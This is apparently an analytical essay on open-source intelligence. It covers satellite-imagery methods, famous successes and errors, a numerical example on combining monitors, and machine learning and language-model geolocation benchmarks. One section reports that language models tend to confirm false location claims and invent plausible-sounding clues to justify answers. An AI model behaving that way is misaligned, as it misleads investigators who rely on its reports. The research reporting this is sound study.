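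Creating another agency also risks repeating the fault that Zegart found before September 2001. The House Intelligence Committee's 2026 review quotes Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, as saying that most of the commission's members believed the attack would have been prevented if the FBI, the CIA and 14 other agencies had been talking to each other. The review also shows how a new body can end up weaker than its designers intended. The commission wanted the National Counterterrorism Center to plan joint operations and assign them to agencies, but the centre never fully took on that role. An open-source agency without Usher's power over purchases might become one more buyer of the same data.

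In the last step of Zegart's argument, secret collectors concentrate on what only they can do. This requires agencies to give up subjects they now cover, and Pulju doubts that they would. He expects them to keep duplicating each other's work unless there is some new way to enforce the division of labor. Zegart's agency might still produce better open-source work, but it would not by itself free many spies for other tasks.

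### Limits that Zegart concedes

Satellite images can show new Chinese missile silos but not what China's leaders intend to do with them. Zegart thinks open sources cannot replace a spy in a foreign leader's inner circle or intercepts of what an adversary writes. This seriously limits open-source intelligence as a remedy for surprise attack, because victims have often seen the forces and misjudged the intention. Israel saw the Syrian build-up in 1973 and still did not expect war, so more photographs of the same tanks would have helped little.

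Outsiders can also spread mistakes quickly. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Reddit users combined police-radio chatter with their own theories and named two innocent people as suspects. News organisations repeated the accusation. Zegart notes that government analysts have to spend time checking such claims and reassuring policymakers. She praises Bellingcat, a group of independent investigators, for controlling quality while relying heavily on volunteers, but nothing obliges other groups to adopt similar controls.

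Even accurate discoveries can do harm by making it harder for leaders to compromise. To end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American nuclear missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba. Zegart suggests that if satellite images had been public, Kennedy might have feared the reaction at home too much to make the deal. She also cites the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The Soviets knew that the United States was covertly arming the Afghan rebels, but both governments pretended otherwise, which helped them avoid a wider confrontation.

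The Cuban example is a guess about what might have happened. Photographs of missiles leaving Turkey would not have revealed the bargain, because images do not show intentions, but journalists would surely have asked about it. Public images of the missiles in Cuba might have mattered more, because Kennedy had about six days to consider his options in secret before he announced the discovery. Publicity on the first day could have brought demands for an immediate air strike. Outside monitoring may therefore help a government see a crisis coming but also make it harder to end.

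### The orthodox reply

Betts doubted similar reforms in 1978, decades before commercial satellites became common. They included organisational consolidation, which brings scattered work under one body, and multiple advocacy, in which several advisers argue rival positions in front of a leader. Zegart's agency would be an example of consolidation, and encouraging outsiders to challenge official analysts resembles multiple advocacy.

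On the orthodox view, one problem with adding monitors is noise. If a hundred groups publish findings about a border, the true warning is harder to pick out among many more false ones. A leader who already believes there will be no attack can also find more evidence for that belief. Harding similarly warns in CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* that with so much data available, a person can find support for any point of view.

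The other orthodox objection is that leaders ignore good warnings, as Israel's did before Hamas's October 2023 attack. According to Harding, an Israeli unit whose job was to challenge prevailing assessments had issued four warnings that Hamas was preparing for a confrontation, and Egypt's intelligence service had told Israel that something big was coming.

Reformists can reply that better organisation helps people to question their assumptions. A 2021 task force on which Zegart served proposed "red cells", teams that would use only open sources and AI to compete with analysts with access to secrets. In Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), she explains that such a team would look for flaws in the official analysis or offer a different one. Zegart also cites the search for Osama bin Laden. CIA analysts had assumed that he was hiding in remote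 mountains, with many guards and without his family, and they found him after abandoning all three assumptions. Analysts can therefore change their minds, but that search lasted nearly ten years, and an agency warning of an attack may have only days.

The Israeli case is a problem for the red-cell idea, because Israel already had such a unit and its leaders ignored it. However, that unit worked from largely the same information as everyone else and reported privately to people who could set its warnings aside, whereas an outside group could publish its warnings. The United States publicised its intelligence about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. This did not deter the attack, but according to Harding it helped persuade European governments to assist Ukraine. Publication gives allies, legislators and the public a chance to act when the first recipient of a warning does not. It does not guarantee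 that anyone will act, since Gazan media had also reported Hamas's drills publicly.

### What a second monitor adds

An example with invented numbers shows how much outside analysts might help, and when more alarms become noise. Suppose a government faces 1,000 tense situations, and 20 of them, or 2 per cent, end in an attack. Its intelligence agency detects 60 per cent of the attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the 980 situations that end peacefully. Outside analysts are less accurate. They detect 50 per cent of the attacks and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the peaceful situations.

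Suppose first that the agency's and the outsiders' errors are independent, so that the outsiders are as likely to be wrong when the agency is wrong as when it is right. The agency misses 40 per cent of attacks and the outsiders miss half of those, so both miss 20 per cent. Acting on an alarm from either therefore detects the other 80 per cent.

| When the government acts | Attacks detected, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Chance that an alarm is true |
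|---|---|---|---|
| The agency raises an alarm | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| The outsiders raise an alarm | 10 | 98 | 9% |
| Either raises an alarm | 16 | 142 | 10% |
| Both raise an alarm | 6 | 5 | 55% |

A government that listens to the outsiders as well as the agency catches four more attacks but also gets 93 more false alarms. An alarm that only the outsiders raise is true about 4 per cent of the time. This supports the usual worry about noise, since a leader who acted on every alarm would be wrong nine times out of ten. If the government waits until both agree, an alarm is much more believable, but it misses 14 of the 20 attacks.

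Which rule is better depends on the cost of responding. If a response would prevent the damage, acting on a 4 per cent chance is worthwhile when the damage would cost at least 25 times as much as the response. Pointing a satellite at the border easily meets that test, but calling up the army may not. A government could sensibly use both rules, looking more closely when either monitor raises an alarm and mobilising when both do.

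The benefit shrinks if the two monitors tend to miss the same attacks. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 when misses are independent and rises towards 1 as they coincide. With a correlation of 0.5, the share of attacks that both miss is:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

Acting on either alarm now detects about 68 per cent of attacks instead of 80 per cent. The outsiders are as accurate as before, but they catch only about a fifth of the attacks that the agency misses, down from half.

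Correlated false alarms weaken confirmation as well. If false alarms also have a correlation of 0.5, an alarm that both monitors raise is true about 19 per cent of the time, which is no better than an alarm from the agency alone. The monitors agree more often, but often because the same thing misled them both.

Independence therefore matters as much as the number of monitors. A third group as accurate as the first outsiders, and independent of both existing monitors, would raise detection from 80 to 90 per cent, although it would also add false alarms. It would add nothing if it only repeated what the first outsiders had published. Analysts who buy the same satellite image, read the same translated post or share the same belief about an enemy may together detect little more than one of them would alone.

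This is a problem for the plans to centralise open-source work. An agency that buys data once and distributes it to everyone saves money, but it also passes any flaw in the data to everyone. Betts raised a related objection to the analysis centres that reformers favoured after the Iraq weapons failure. According to a review of his 2007 book *Enemies of Intelligence* in the CIA's journal, he thought such centres reduce competition between analysts. Close partnerships with outsiders could have the same effect if they start to adopt official assumptions. A red cell would need its own sources, and its members should reach a judgment before they see the official one.

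## How do outsiders find hidden military activity, and how often are they right?

Outside analysts' usefulness as a second monitor depends on their accuracy. Nobody has an overall figure for how often they are right, but their methods and their best-known successes and mistakes show which kinds of claim deserve more trust.

### The method

*A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025) demonstrates the method on two CFR-600 nuclear reactors on China's south-east coast. Christina Krawec has worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The reactors interest outsiders because they can produce more plutonium than they consume, and China could use plutonium in warheads.

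The analyst starts with a hypothesis and works out what should be visible if it is true. For this kind of reactor, Krawec expected a building 40 to 50 metres long, probably with a domed roof, as well as a tall ventilation stack and channels for seawater. She did not expect steam from the stack, because liquid sodium cools the reactor. An analyst who did not know this might wrongly conclude from the lack of steam that the reactor was switched off.

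Analysts next search for images. Sharp images are expensive, so analysts often check free, coarser ones for signs of change and then buy detailed images of the places that look interesting. Krawec calls this "tipping and cueing".

The analyst then compares pictures from different dates. An image from September 2022 shows the outline of a reactor vessel in the unfinished building, which confirms the building's purpose. By May 2025 water was flowing from the site into the sea, and Krawec concluded that at least one reactor was probably running. The Pentagon was more cautious, judging in December 2025 that the first reactor was "probably still undergoing testing". The flowing water could fit either account, since engineers might also run the cooling system during tests.

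Photographs taken on the ground can add detail, but the analyst has to establish where they were taken by matching fixed features such as ridges, roads and buildings to a satellite image, a process called geolocation. Krawec matched a photograph of the construction work to the outline of the second reactor. She also recommends checking company announcements, trade records, technical papers and news reports, which may give dates and purposes that a satellite image of a roof can't show.

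Finally, the analyst publishes the finding so that others can challenge it. A good annotated image includes its date and source, and preferably its coordinates, so that a sceptic can check the same place. Analysts use words such as "possible" and "likely" to show how sure they are. Zegart (2023), in *Understanding Nuclear Threats*, notes that peer review is voluntary outside government, so a finding may not get a serious check until after it has made the news.

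### What satellites can show

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At a resolution of 3 metres, a 45-metre reactor building is 15 pixels long and a 9-metre lorry is three. At 50 centimetres, the building is 90 pixels long and the lorry is 18. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that around 2010 the best affordable images had a resolution of about one metre, which was enough to spot an aircraft on a runway but not to identify its type. Several companies now offer 25 centimetres or better.

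The revisit rate is how often a satellite or fleet photographs the same place. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free, return every five days. If cloud hides a site on 60 per cent of those visits, an analyst gets a usable picture only every twelve or thirteen days on average, and can easily miss anything that happens in between.

Different sensors record different things:

| Sensor | What it records | What it can reveal | Main limits |
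|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Reflected sunlight | Buildings, vehicles, digging, and shadows that indicate height | Needs daylight and a clear view; cannot show what is under a roof |
| Thermal | Heat from the ground and buildings | Fires, and signs that a plant is running | Terrain and roofing materials can mislead |
| Radar | Echoes of the satellite's own radio pulses | Shapes and disturbed ground, even at night or through cloud | Looks unlike a photograph and takes training to interpret |

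Radar satellites get a detailed picture by combining echoes from many points along their path. If a satellite later repeats the same path, analysts can compare the two sets of echoes to find slight changes in the ground. Korda explains that this can show that something, perhaps heavy vehicles, disturbed a road between two dates, even when an ordinary photograph shows only a road. The comparison does not show what any vehicles were carrying.

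Thermal images need similar care. At Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, the shape of the valley and the heat-absorbing roofs can hide or exaggerate the warmth of a working plant. Good commercial thermal images can also be hard to get. Krawec notes that HotSat-1, a commercial thermal satellite, failed six months after launch.

### Explaining an event afterwards

At about 2 a.m. on 2 July 2020, a fire broke out at Natanz, Iran's main site for enriching uranium. Iranian officials said it had affected only an "industrial shed" under construction, and state media released pictures of a scorched brick building. Outside analysts identified the building the same day (Gambrell 2020, *AP report*). Data from a US government satellite that tracks fires placed the blaze in the north-west corner of the site. Fabian Hinz, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, used satellite images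 and an Iranian television programme to show that the building was a new plant for making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. David Albright reached the same conclusion. His research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, had studied the plant while Iran was building it.

The cause was harder to establish. In *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, published on 8 July, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020) reported extensive damage and a possible crater, and thought an explosive device might well have been involved. They then combined a sharper image with earlier ones to get a three-dimensional view, in which the crater looked more like a pile of rubble. Their *Update on Assessing the Detonation at the Natanz Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2020), published the next day, allowed for a gas-pipe explosion and listed an accident, a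 planted device and a cyberattack as possible causes.

Nobody outside government warned of the explosion, but outsiders showed within hours that Iran's account was misleading. Iran later admitted that the damage was significant. The Iran Primer reports that Israeli officials did not deny involvement. If Israel was responsible, its leaders knew the target and the cause in advance.

Bellingcat also made its name by explaining events that had already happened. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. Bellingcat used photographs and videos posted online to follow the missile launcher's route and trace the launcher to a Russian army brigade. In March 2018 two men poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British police published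 the names the suspects had travelled under, and Bellingcat found their real identities.

CSIS describes how Bellingcat investigated a later case, the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. The researcher Christo Grozev compared leaked phone records and flight records with Navalny's account of his travels, looking for agents who seemed to be following him. One agent had turned on his phone on the night of the poisoning, and it connected to a mast just north of Navalny's hotel. Repeated shared journeys and a phone near the scene are much harder to explain as coincidence than a single shared journey. Because it relied on leaked records, this work is at the edge of what counts as open source.

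In the MH17 and Skripal cases, governments already knew part of what Bellingcat reported. American officials blamed a missile fired from separatist territory within days of the crash, and the British government had said the Skripal suspects were Russian military intelligence officers before Bellingcat named them. Bellingcat added names, details and evidence that the public could examine.

### Finding missile silos before they are armed

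Outsiders can give earlier notice of things that take years to build. In September 2019, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that tracks nuclear forces, described a Chinese missile training area near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia. He had found it by geolocating a military exercise shown in a state television clip. China was building new kinds of missile silo there under inflatable domes like those used to cover tennis courts. The domes hid the work and protected the silos from the weather, but they also gave analysts a distinctive shape to look for.

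Decker Eveleth, who worked with Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute, found many more of these domes in the desert near Yumen, in north-west China. The Washington Post's *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021) reported the discovery on 30 June and put the number of construction sites at 119. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, counted 120. They used almost daily images from the satellite company Planet, at a resolution of 3 metres. The field covers about 700 square miles and a high-resolution image covers about 30, so even an analyst who already knew where the field was would have needed at least 24 such images to cover it once.

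In late July Matt Korda, Kristensen's colleague at FAS, found a second field near Hami. A research unit at the US Air Force's Air University disclosed a third, near Ordos, in mid-August. Kristensen and Korda (2021) thought China might be building nearly 300 silos in all. Korda now puts the total for the three fields at 320.

The Middlebury and FAS teams worked separately, but their findings were not fully independent because both relied on the domes Kristensen had identified and both used Planet's images. If the domes had covered something else, both teams would have made the same mistake. Some people did suggest that the sites were for windmills, but some images showed circular pits before the domes went up, and US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, publicly supported the findings.

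Work at Yumen began in March 2020, although most of it took place after February 2021. Lewis and Eveleth at first missed the early construction, then corrected their date. The public learned of the field 15 months after work started, but before the Pentagon reported any missiles in it.

The US government probably knew about the silos much earlier. Defence officials had said for years that China would at least double its stock of warheads, but had published no supporting details. In April 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress that a "breathtaking expansion" was under way. Two political scientists writing for Good Authority suggest that officials may have kept quiet about the silos to protect their sources, or to avoid public pressure for a confrontation with China. Richard welcomed the outside findings and, according to The Cipher Brief, asked people who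 enjoy studying satellite images of China, "can I suggest you keep looking?"

Counting silos was easier than finding out what was in them. China might move a few missiles among many silos, so that an attacker would not know which to hit. Lewis leaned strongly towards this explanation and Eveleth was neutral. Kristensen and Korda asked why China would need more than one silo field to do this. In December 2025 the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, replied that FAS had not found enough evidence in satellite images to corroborate this, but accepted that the Pentagon might have secret sources.

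The disagreement affects estimates of China's whole arsenal. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) estimates it at about 600 warheads, close to the Pentagon's figure. But the outsiders can reproduce the Pentagon's number only by assuming that a significant number of the new silos have warheads assigned to them.

More recent discoveries also depend on interpreting buildings from outside. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) describes a suspected new uranium enrichment plant in North Korea. Its construction first became visible in an image from 9 December 2024. Other outside analysts also thought it was an enrichment plant because it resembled plants abroad and a building at Kangson, near Pyongyang. The Kangson building is only suspected to be an enrichment plant, so if analysts are wrong about it, they could also be wrong about the one at Yongbyon.

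In July 2026, Kobayashi (2026) reported in *Satellite Image Analysis* that a Chinese plant for recovering plutonium from used reactor fuel had probably started work. Equipment next to the plant had been giving off steam periodically since January. The steam is evidence that the plant is operating, but it does not show how much plutonium it has produced. In both cases, outsiders gave notice of a growing ability to make weapons material, though governments that watch these sites with their own satellites may well have known first.

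### Seeing the forces but doubting the intention

According to CSIS, commercial satellite images, social media and other data helped expose Russian deployments well before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Analysts could see the camps and armoured vehicles, but not whether President Putin had decided to use them. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then announced a withdrawal. Many European officials and outside experts thought Putin was again trying to win concessions by threatening war.

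This gave advance warning, but only of what Russia was able to do. The American and British governments knew more, including the planned invasion date, which they gave to Ukraine's leaders. CSIS thinks the unclassified evidence probably encouraged the Biden administration to publish some of its secret intelligence. Sceptics could use commercial images to check that the troops were there, but they had to trust Washington about what the troops would do. Some were reluctant to, after the American mistakes about Iraqi weapons.

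Once the war began, Russia's intention was clear, and information from the public became useful to commanders. By one estimate, 260,000 Ukrainians reported Russian positions through a government app in the first month. Ukrainian officers also looked up village shops on Google Maps and called the owners to ask whether they could see any Russians.

### When outsiders are wrong

Ordinary structures can look suspicious from above. In Defense One's *Today, Everyone’s a Nuclear Spy*, Zegart lists mistakes that amateurs publicised before anyone corrected them. They mistook a livestock pen for an Indian nuclear test site and the round foundation of a hotel for the beginnings of a secret nuclear plant. Advocacy groups, crowds and university researchers have made more serious errors.

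On 24 February 2015, during Iran's nuclear talks with world powers, an exiled opposition group called the National Council of Resistance of Iran claimed that Iran was secretly enriching uranium under a site in Tehran. The group called the site Lavizan-3 and produced satellite images and a photograph of a door, which it said was lined with lead to keep radiation in. The claim was worth checking because, as The Washington Times (2015) noted, the group had exposed the real plant at Natanz more than a decade earlier.

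Other outsiders showed within a week that the evidence was false. In *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (2015), Phillip Baxter, then a doctoral student, listed what an underground enrichment plant would need and looked for it in satellite images. He found no electrical substation, no tunnel entrance for lorries and no patches of melted snow where warm air would escape. He added that a lead-lined door would be pointless, because a couple of sheets of paper stop the alpha radiation from uranium. Lewis's team found that the photograph of the door came from a commercial Iranian website. They also traced someone who had visited the alleged plant, which belonged to a company that made identity documents.

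Baxter looked at more than a dozen images from ten years and never saw a vehicle in the grounds. That is little more than one image a year, so he could easily have missed a lorry that came for an hour. The ground above the supposed plant had not changed since 2004, which is much stronger evidence against the claim because a large excavation usually leaves traces that last for years. The day after the exiles' warning, Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that officials were already well aware of the site, and that nobody had yet shown it to be nuclear.

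After the Boston Marathon bombing, Reddit users named two wrong suspects without establishing that either had been involved. A resemblance to someone in a photograph is weak evidence. If one person in 1,000 looks enough like a blurred picture to be mistaken for the suspect, a city of 600,000 contains about 600 such people. An investigator needs separate evidence, such as proof that the person was at the scene.

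The Reddit users were explaining an attack that had already happened, and the FBI had evidence they lacked. Their mistake also did more harm than most errors about buildings. A correction may be enough when an analyst mislabels a factory, but a person falsely accused of terrorism can face threats immediately, and many who read the accusation will never see the correction.

Diligent researchers can also go badly wrong. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. VOA reports that 20 of his students spent three years on the subject and translated 1.5 million Chinese characters. They gathered a lot of information about China's military tunnels, which Karber thought might be more than 3,000 miles long. But Kulacki (2011), in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, pointed out that his warhead figure was 10 to 15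 times larger than most estimates. FAS estimated that China had about 240 warheads.

Karber had good evidence that China had tunnels, but poor evidence about what was in them. In Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), Lewis argued that China did not have enough plutonium for 3,000 warheads. He traced all of Karber's sources on the subject to a single post by an internet troll in the mid-1990s. Several documents that seemed to support each other were therefore repeating one unreliable claim.

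Karber's estimate was supposed to warn of a hidden danger, but the US government already had better figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* reports that General Robert Kehler, then the head of Strategic Command, rejected the high estimates. Such estimates didn't come only from amateurs, since a former commander of Russia's missile forces had also published one of 1,600 to 1,800 warheads. In the Federation of American Scientists' *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen complained that headlines had already spread Karber's number. Zegart writes that it led to congressional hearings and made Pentagon officials spend time defending estimates that were right. Assuming that each of China's 320 new silos holds a new missile risks repeating Karber's mistake.

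### Why there is no accuracy rate

Nobody can calculate from the famous cases how often outsiders are right, because analysts rarely publish searches that found nothing or suspicions they abandoned. A government that fears surprise needs to know how many hidden sites outsiders missed, but no complete list exists to compare with their findings. If outsiders announced 20 secret sites and later evidence confirmed 18, they would have been right 90 per cent of the time. But those 18 would be only 30 per cent of the total if there were 60 secret sites, and 3 per cent if there were 600.

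Even published claims can be hard to judge for accuracy. Governments hold much of the evidence that could confirm them and may release it only when it suits their policy. Estimates of the same arsenal can also differ widely. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, a Swedish research institute put China's stockpile at 350 warheads in 2021, while the Pentagon's 2020 report put it in the low 200s. Some findings are partly right. At Natanz, analysts correctly identified the building but soon had to revise their account of the explosion.

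Outside estimates can rarely be checked directly, but one could be in 2010. Kristensen and Robert Norris were about to publish an estimate that the United States had 5,100 warheads when the Obama administration declassified the true figure of 5,113, which put their error at about a quarter of one per cent. This is impressive, but the United States publishes far more about its nuclear forces than China does, and errors in different parts of an estimate can cancel out. The method has been less reliable for China. The Federation of American Scientists once announced that China's stockpile, at about 200 warheads, seemed to be only half as large as previously thought. It also noted that past American intelligence projections had been far too high, so official figures are an imperfect standard too.

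Researchers could test how well analysts identify secret military sites by showing them old images of secret sites whose purpose is now known, mixed with images of ordinary factories and farms, and asking how likely each was to be military. The test would not measure how well analysts find a site in a desert, and it might overstate how well they would do today, because governments learn to hide clues. For example, David Schmerler, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute, used other objects in an official photograph to measure a North Korean nuclear device and locate the building it was in. The next photograph of a warhead that North Korea released showed it in an otherwise empty room.

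## How much does machine learning add to open-source analysis?

Software can now do some of the searching and measuring that analysts such as Decker Eveleth and David Schmerler did themselves. Machine-learning systems learn patterns from examples and apply them to new data. Some do a single job, such as spotting aircraft. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text and often pictures, and can attempt almost any task a user describes. Both kinds save time on searching, but analysts have to use some of that time to check the results.

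### Searching satellite images

To train a neural network to find missile sites, a programmer gives it thousands of small squares of satellite imagery, some with a site and some without, and adjusts it until it usually classifies them correctly. The network then scores every square of a new region, and a person checks the squares with the highest scores.

In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri measured how much time machine learning saved in a search of satellite images. The search area was about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China, near Taiwan, and contained 16 anti-aircraft missile sites. Such sites are fairly easy to recognise, because most have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post. Three students who had each spent hundreds of hours studying satellite images took an average of 60 hours to search the area by eye.

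The researchers then trained a network on 94 sites elsewhere in China, and multiplied the examples by rotating, flipping and shifting the pictures. Four people with no experience checked the places the network picked out. They were about as accurate as the students and took 42 minutes on average, which made the search roughly 80 times faster. All four missed the same site, as did two reviewers with more experience, because none of them was shown it. The network had detected the site with near certainty, but another piece of software discarded isolated detections as probable mistakes.

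The team had 94 examples because someone had already catalogued China's missile sites, but there may be no examples of a new kind of weapon. A follow-up on the same problem, *Broad area search and detection of surface to air missile sites*, reduced errors by looking for the parts of a site separately and combining the results. Some newer models can search for an object from a written description, which reduces the need for labelled examples.

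Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose an analyst has a million image tiles, 20 of which contain a secret site, and needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. A detector with 95 per cent sensitivity flags 19 of the 20 sites. If it also flags 0.1 per cent of the empty tiles, it adds 1,000 false alarms, so the analyst has 1,019 tiles to check. The table compares this detector with two worse ones.

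| Sites detected | Empty tiles flagged | Tiles to check | Hours of checking | Real sites among them | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,019 | 8.5 | 19 | 2% |
| 95% | 1% | 10,019 | 83 | 19 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,010 | 8.4 | 10 | 1% |

The first detector cuts four years of work to about a day. It misses one site, though an analyst checking a million tiles by eye would probably miss some too. But 98 per cent of its flags are wrong, so an outside group that published the list unchecked would do more harm than good.

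Change detection software lines up two images of the same place and marks the differences, and is designed to ignore shadows, crops and clouds. This can help when analysts don't know what they are looking for, since any large excavation will stand out. The software's accuracy in war is less certain. DSIAC's *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images*, from a US defence research service, notes that most research on damaged buildings has used natural disasters. A system that performs well on a district flattened by an earthquake may miss a single hole left in a roof by a missile.

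### Locating photographs

Software can locate a photograph by comparing it with pictures whose locations are known. *Pinpoint* (Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves a list of likely places from holiday photos and street-level images, then ranks them using evidence from nearby pictures. A general-purpose language model instead relies on what it has learned about road markings, plants, buildings and signs.

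The best language models are now close to expert players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a street-level picture was taken. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including on 42 rounds from the game's world championships. The best model averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to an error of about 207 kilometres. The human experts averaged 4,770 points, or about 70 kilometres. The comparison is rough because the human figure takes the better of two players in each round, and the players had a map but only one minute, while the models had no map but could take up to 40 steps to look around. Newer models have come out since, so the gap may be smaller now.

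For an investigator, the game's scoring is far too generous. A guess that is 200 kilometres out still earns 87 per cent of the points, but someone checking a war video needs to know the street. In a separate task, the five models best at naming places identified the right country 82 to 89 per cent of the time but named only three to five of eleven streets correctly. Web search did not reliably help, because some models used up their steps searching and never answered.

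The test also provides little evidence about some of the places outsiders most want to see, because it uses Google Street View, which has few or no pictures of mainland China and much of Russia and Africa. *GeoContext* (2026) has a similar gap because its images came from volunteers, few of whom work in China.

A model's correct answer is more useful when a person can check the reasons for it. For *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three top GeoGuessr players wrote down the clues behind their answers for 500 scenes. The best model named the right country 91 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for the best player. The gap in reasoning was wider, since on a 100-point scale of agreement with an expert's clues, the players averaged 57 when compared with each other and no model scored above 44. A model that was told the location but never saw the picture still scored 18 by inventing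 plausible clues. Models often jumped to a conclusion and then found reasons for it.

In August 2025 Bellingcat tested 24 models on 20 of its researchers' holiday photographs, as GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes. Google's AI Mode did best, and was the only model to recognise a beach hotel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most older models named the country but not the town, and many chose Scheveningen, which has a Ferris wheel on its pier. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked a beach in France. It did worse overall than an older OpenAI model that had won Bellingcat's test two months earlier. OpenAI had since withdrawn that older model. Twenty photographs are too few to rank similar models, and the models tested are now old. But the episode shows that an outside group can suddenly lose its best tool when a company updates its product.

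Models can also mislead someone who asks a leading question. *GeoContext* finds that they tend to confirm false claims about where a picture was taken, so asking "where is this?" is safer than asking "is this Tehran?". One mistake can lead to others. In a 2025 test for the Columbia Journalism Review, Aisvarya Chandrasekar found that models that misidentified the location often got the date and photographer wrong too. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted in Willison (2025), compares AI geolocation to an electric whisk, which does the same job as a hand whisk but faster, though the cook still has to check the result.

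### Text, records and whole investigations

Phillip Karber's students spent three years on translations that a language model could now draft in hours. But faster translation would not have corrected his estimate of how many nuclear warheads China had, because it would only have turned up more copies of the same unreliable claim.

Studies of other professions suggest that AI helps more with reading than with judgment. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) compared public-sector staff who had AI with a control group. Those with AI answered questions about documents 34 per cent faster, and evaluators rated their answers 17 per cent better. On a data-analysis task, their answers were 12 per cent worse and they saved no significant time. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied financial analysts whose data supplier introduced an AI platform. The analysts' reports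 then drew on 40 per cent more sources, but their forecasts became less accurate. Machine forecasts based on much the same information did not get worse, which suggests that the analysts had more material than they could absorb. This resembles Wohlstetter's problem of noise, and intelligence analysts could well have the same trouble.

Linking records means working out which entries in different databases refer to the same person, ship or company. Software compares names, birth dates and addresses, and estimates how likely each pair is to match. Comparing 1,000 suspected officers with a million airline passengers involves a billion pairs, so software that wrongly matches one pair in a million will produce about 1,000 false matches. AI can speed up the kind of matching that exposed Navalny's poisoners, but an investigator still needs several matches pointing to the same person before naming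 them.

An AI agent combines these tasks. It is a language model that chooses a tool, such as a search engine or company register, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found no standard test for comparing such systems. More than twenty of the studies raised concerns about models inventing facts, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system did so. That study reported a rate of 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

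How well models perform depends heavily on the test. Palmieri and colleagues describe one in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72 per cent. In another, models had to sort reports, research a threat and write it up, as a working analyst would. None met analysts' standards for describing complex attackers or for report quality. AI agents have improved a great deal since many of these studies, so the results are a poor guide to what the best agents can do today.

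Even recent models still have difficulty looking for evidence. Mao and colleagues also asked their 23 models to explore a street and find, read or count objects that were out of view at the start. No model succeeded more than 35 per cent of the time. The researchers examined four models' failures across all the tasks and found that most involved poor navigation or planning, such as losing track of where the model had already looked. An investigator would struggle to spot such errors in a fluent final report.

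### Fakes from the 2026 Iran war

AI has also made false evidence easy to make. During the Iran war the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted satellite images that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. The post got more than 950,000 views. *Fact check* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, found that the images showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the position of the vehicles. According to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, a hidden watermark showed that Google's AI had made at least part of the "after" picture.

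Genuine satellite images showed that Iran had damaged the Bahrain base, so a checker who asked only whether the base had been hit might have accepted the fake. Checkers caught it partly because the forger had started from a public picture, which they could find. If a government started from an unpublished image taken by its own satellite, checkers would have no original to compare with the fake.

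DW documented other fakes from the war. One image of burning oil fields in Qatar carried the visible watermark of Google's Gemini model. Another, from an account impersonating the Chinese satellite-analysis company MizarVision, showed a real refinery with near-identical plumes of smoke added. Satellite companies restricted their sharpest images during the war, which left fewer genuine pictures to compare with the fakes.

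Professional news organisations were fooled too. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) traced AI-made photographs from an Iranian agency called SalamPix to a French agency, which passed them to picture agencies across Europe. DW, Der Spiegel and the Dutch broadcaster RTL all published SalamPix images. The largest Dutch news agency removed about 1,000 photographs from its database because it suspected some were fake. Seeing the same picture at three agencies might have wrongly reassured an editor, because all three had got it from the same source.

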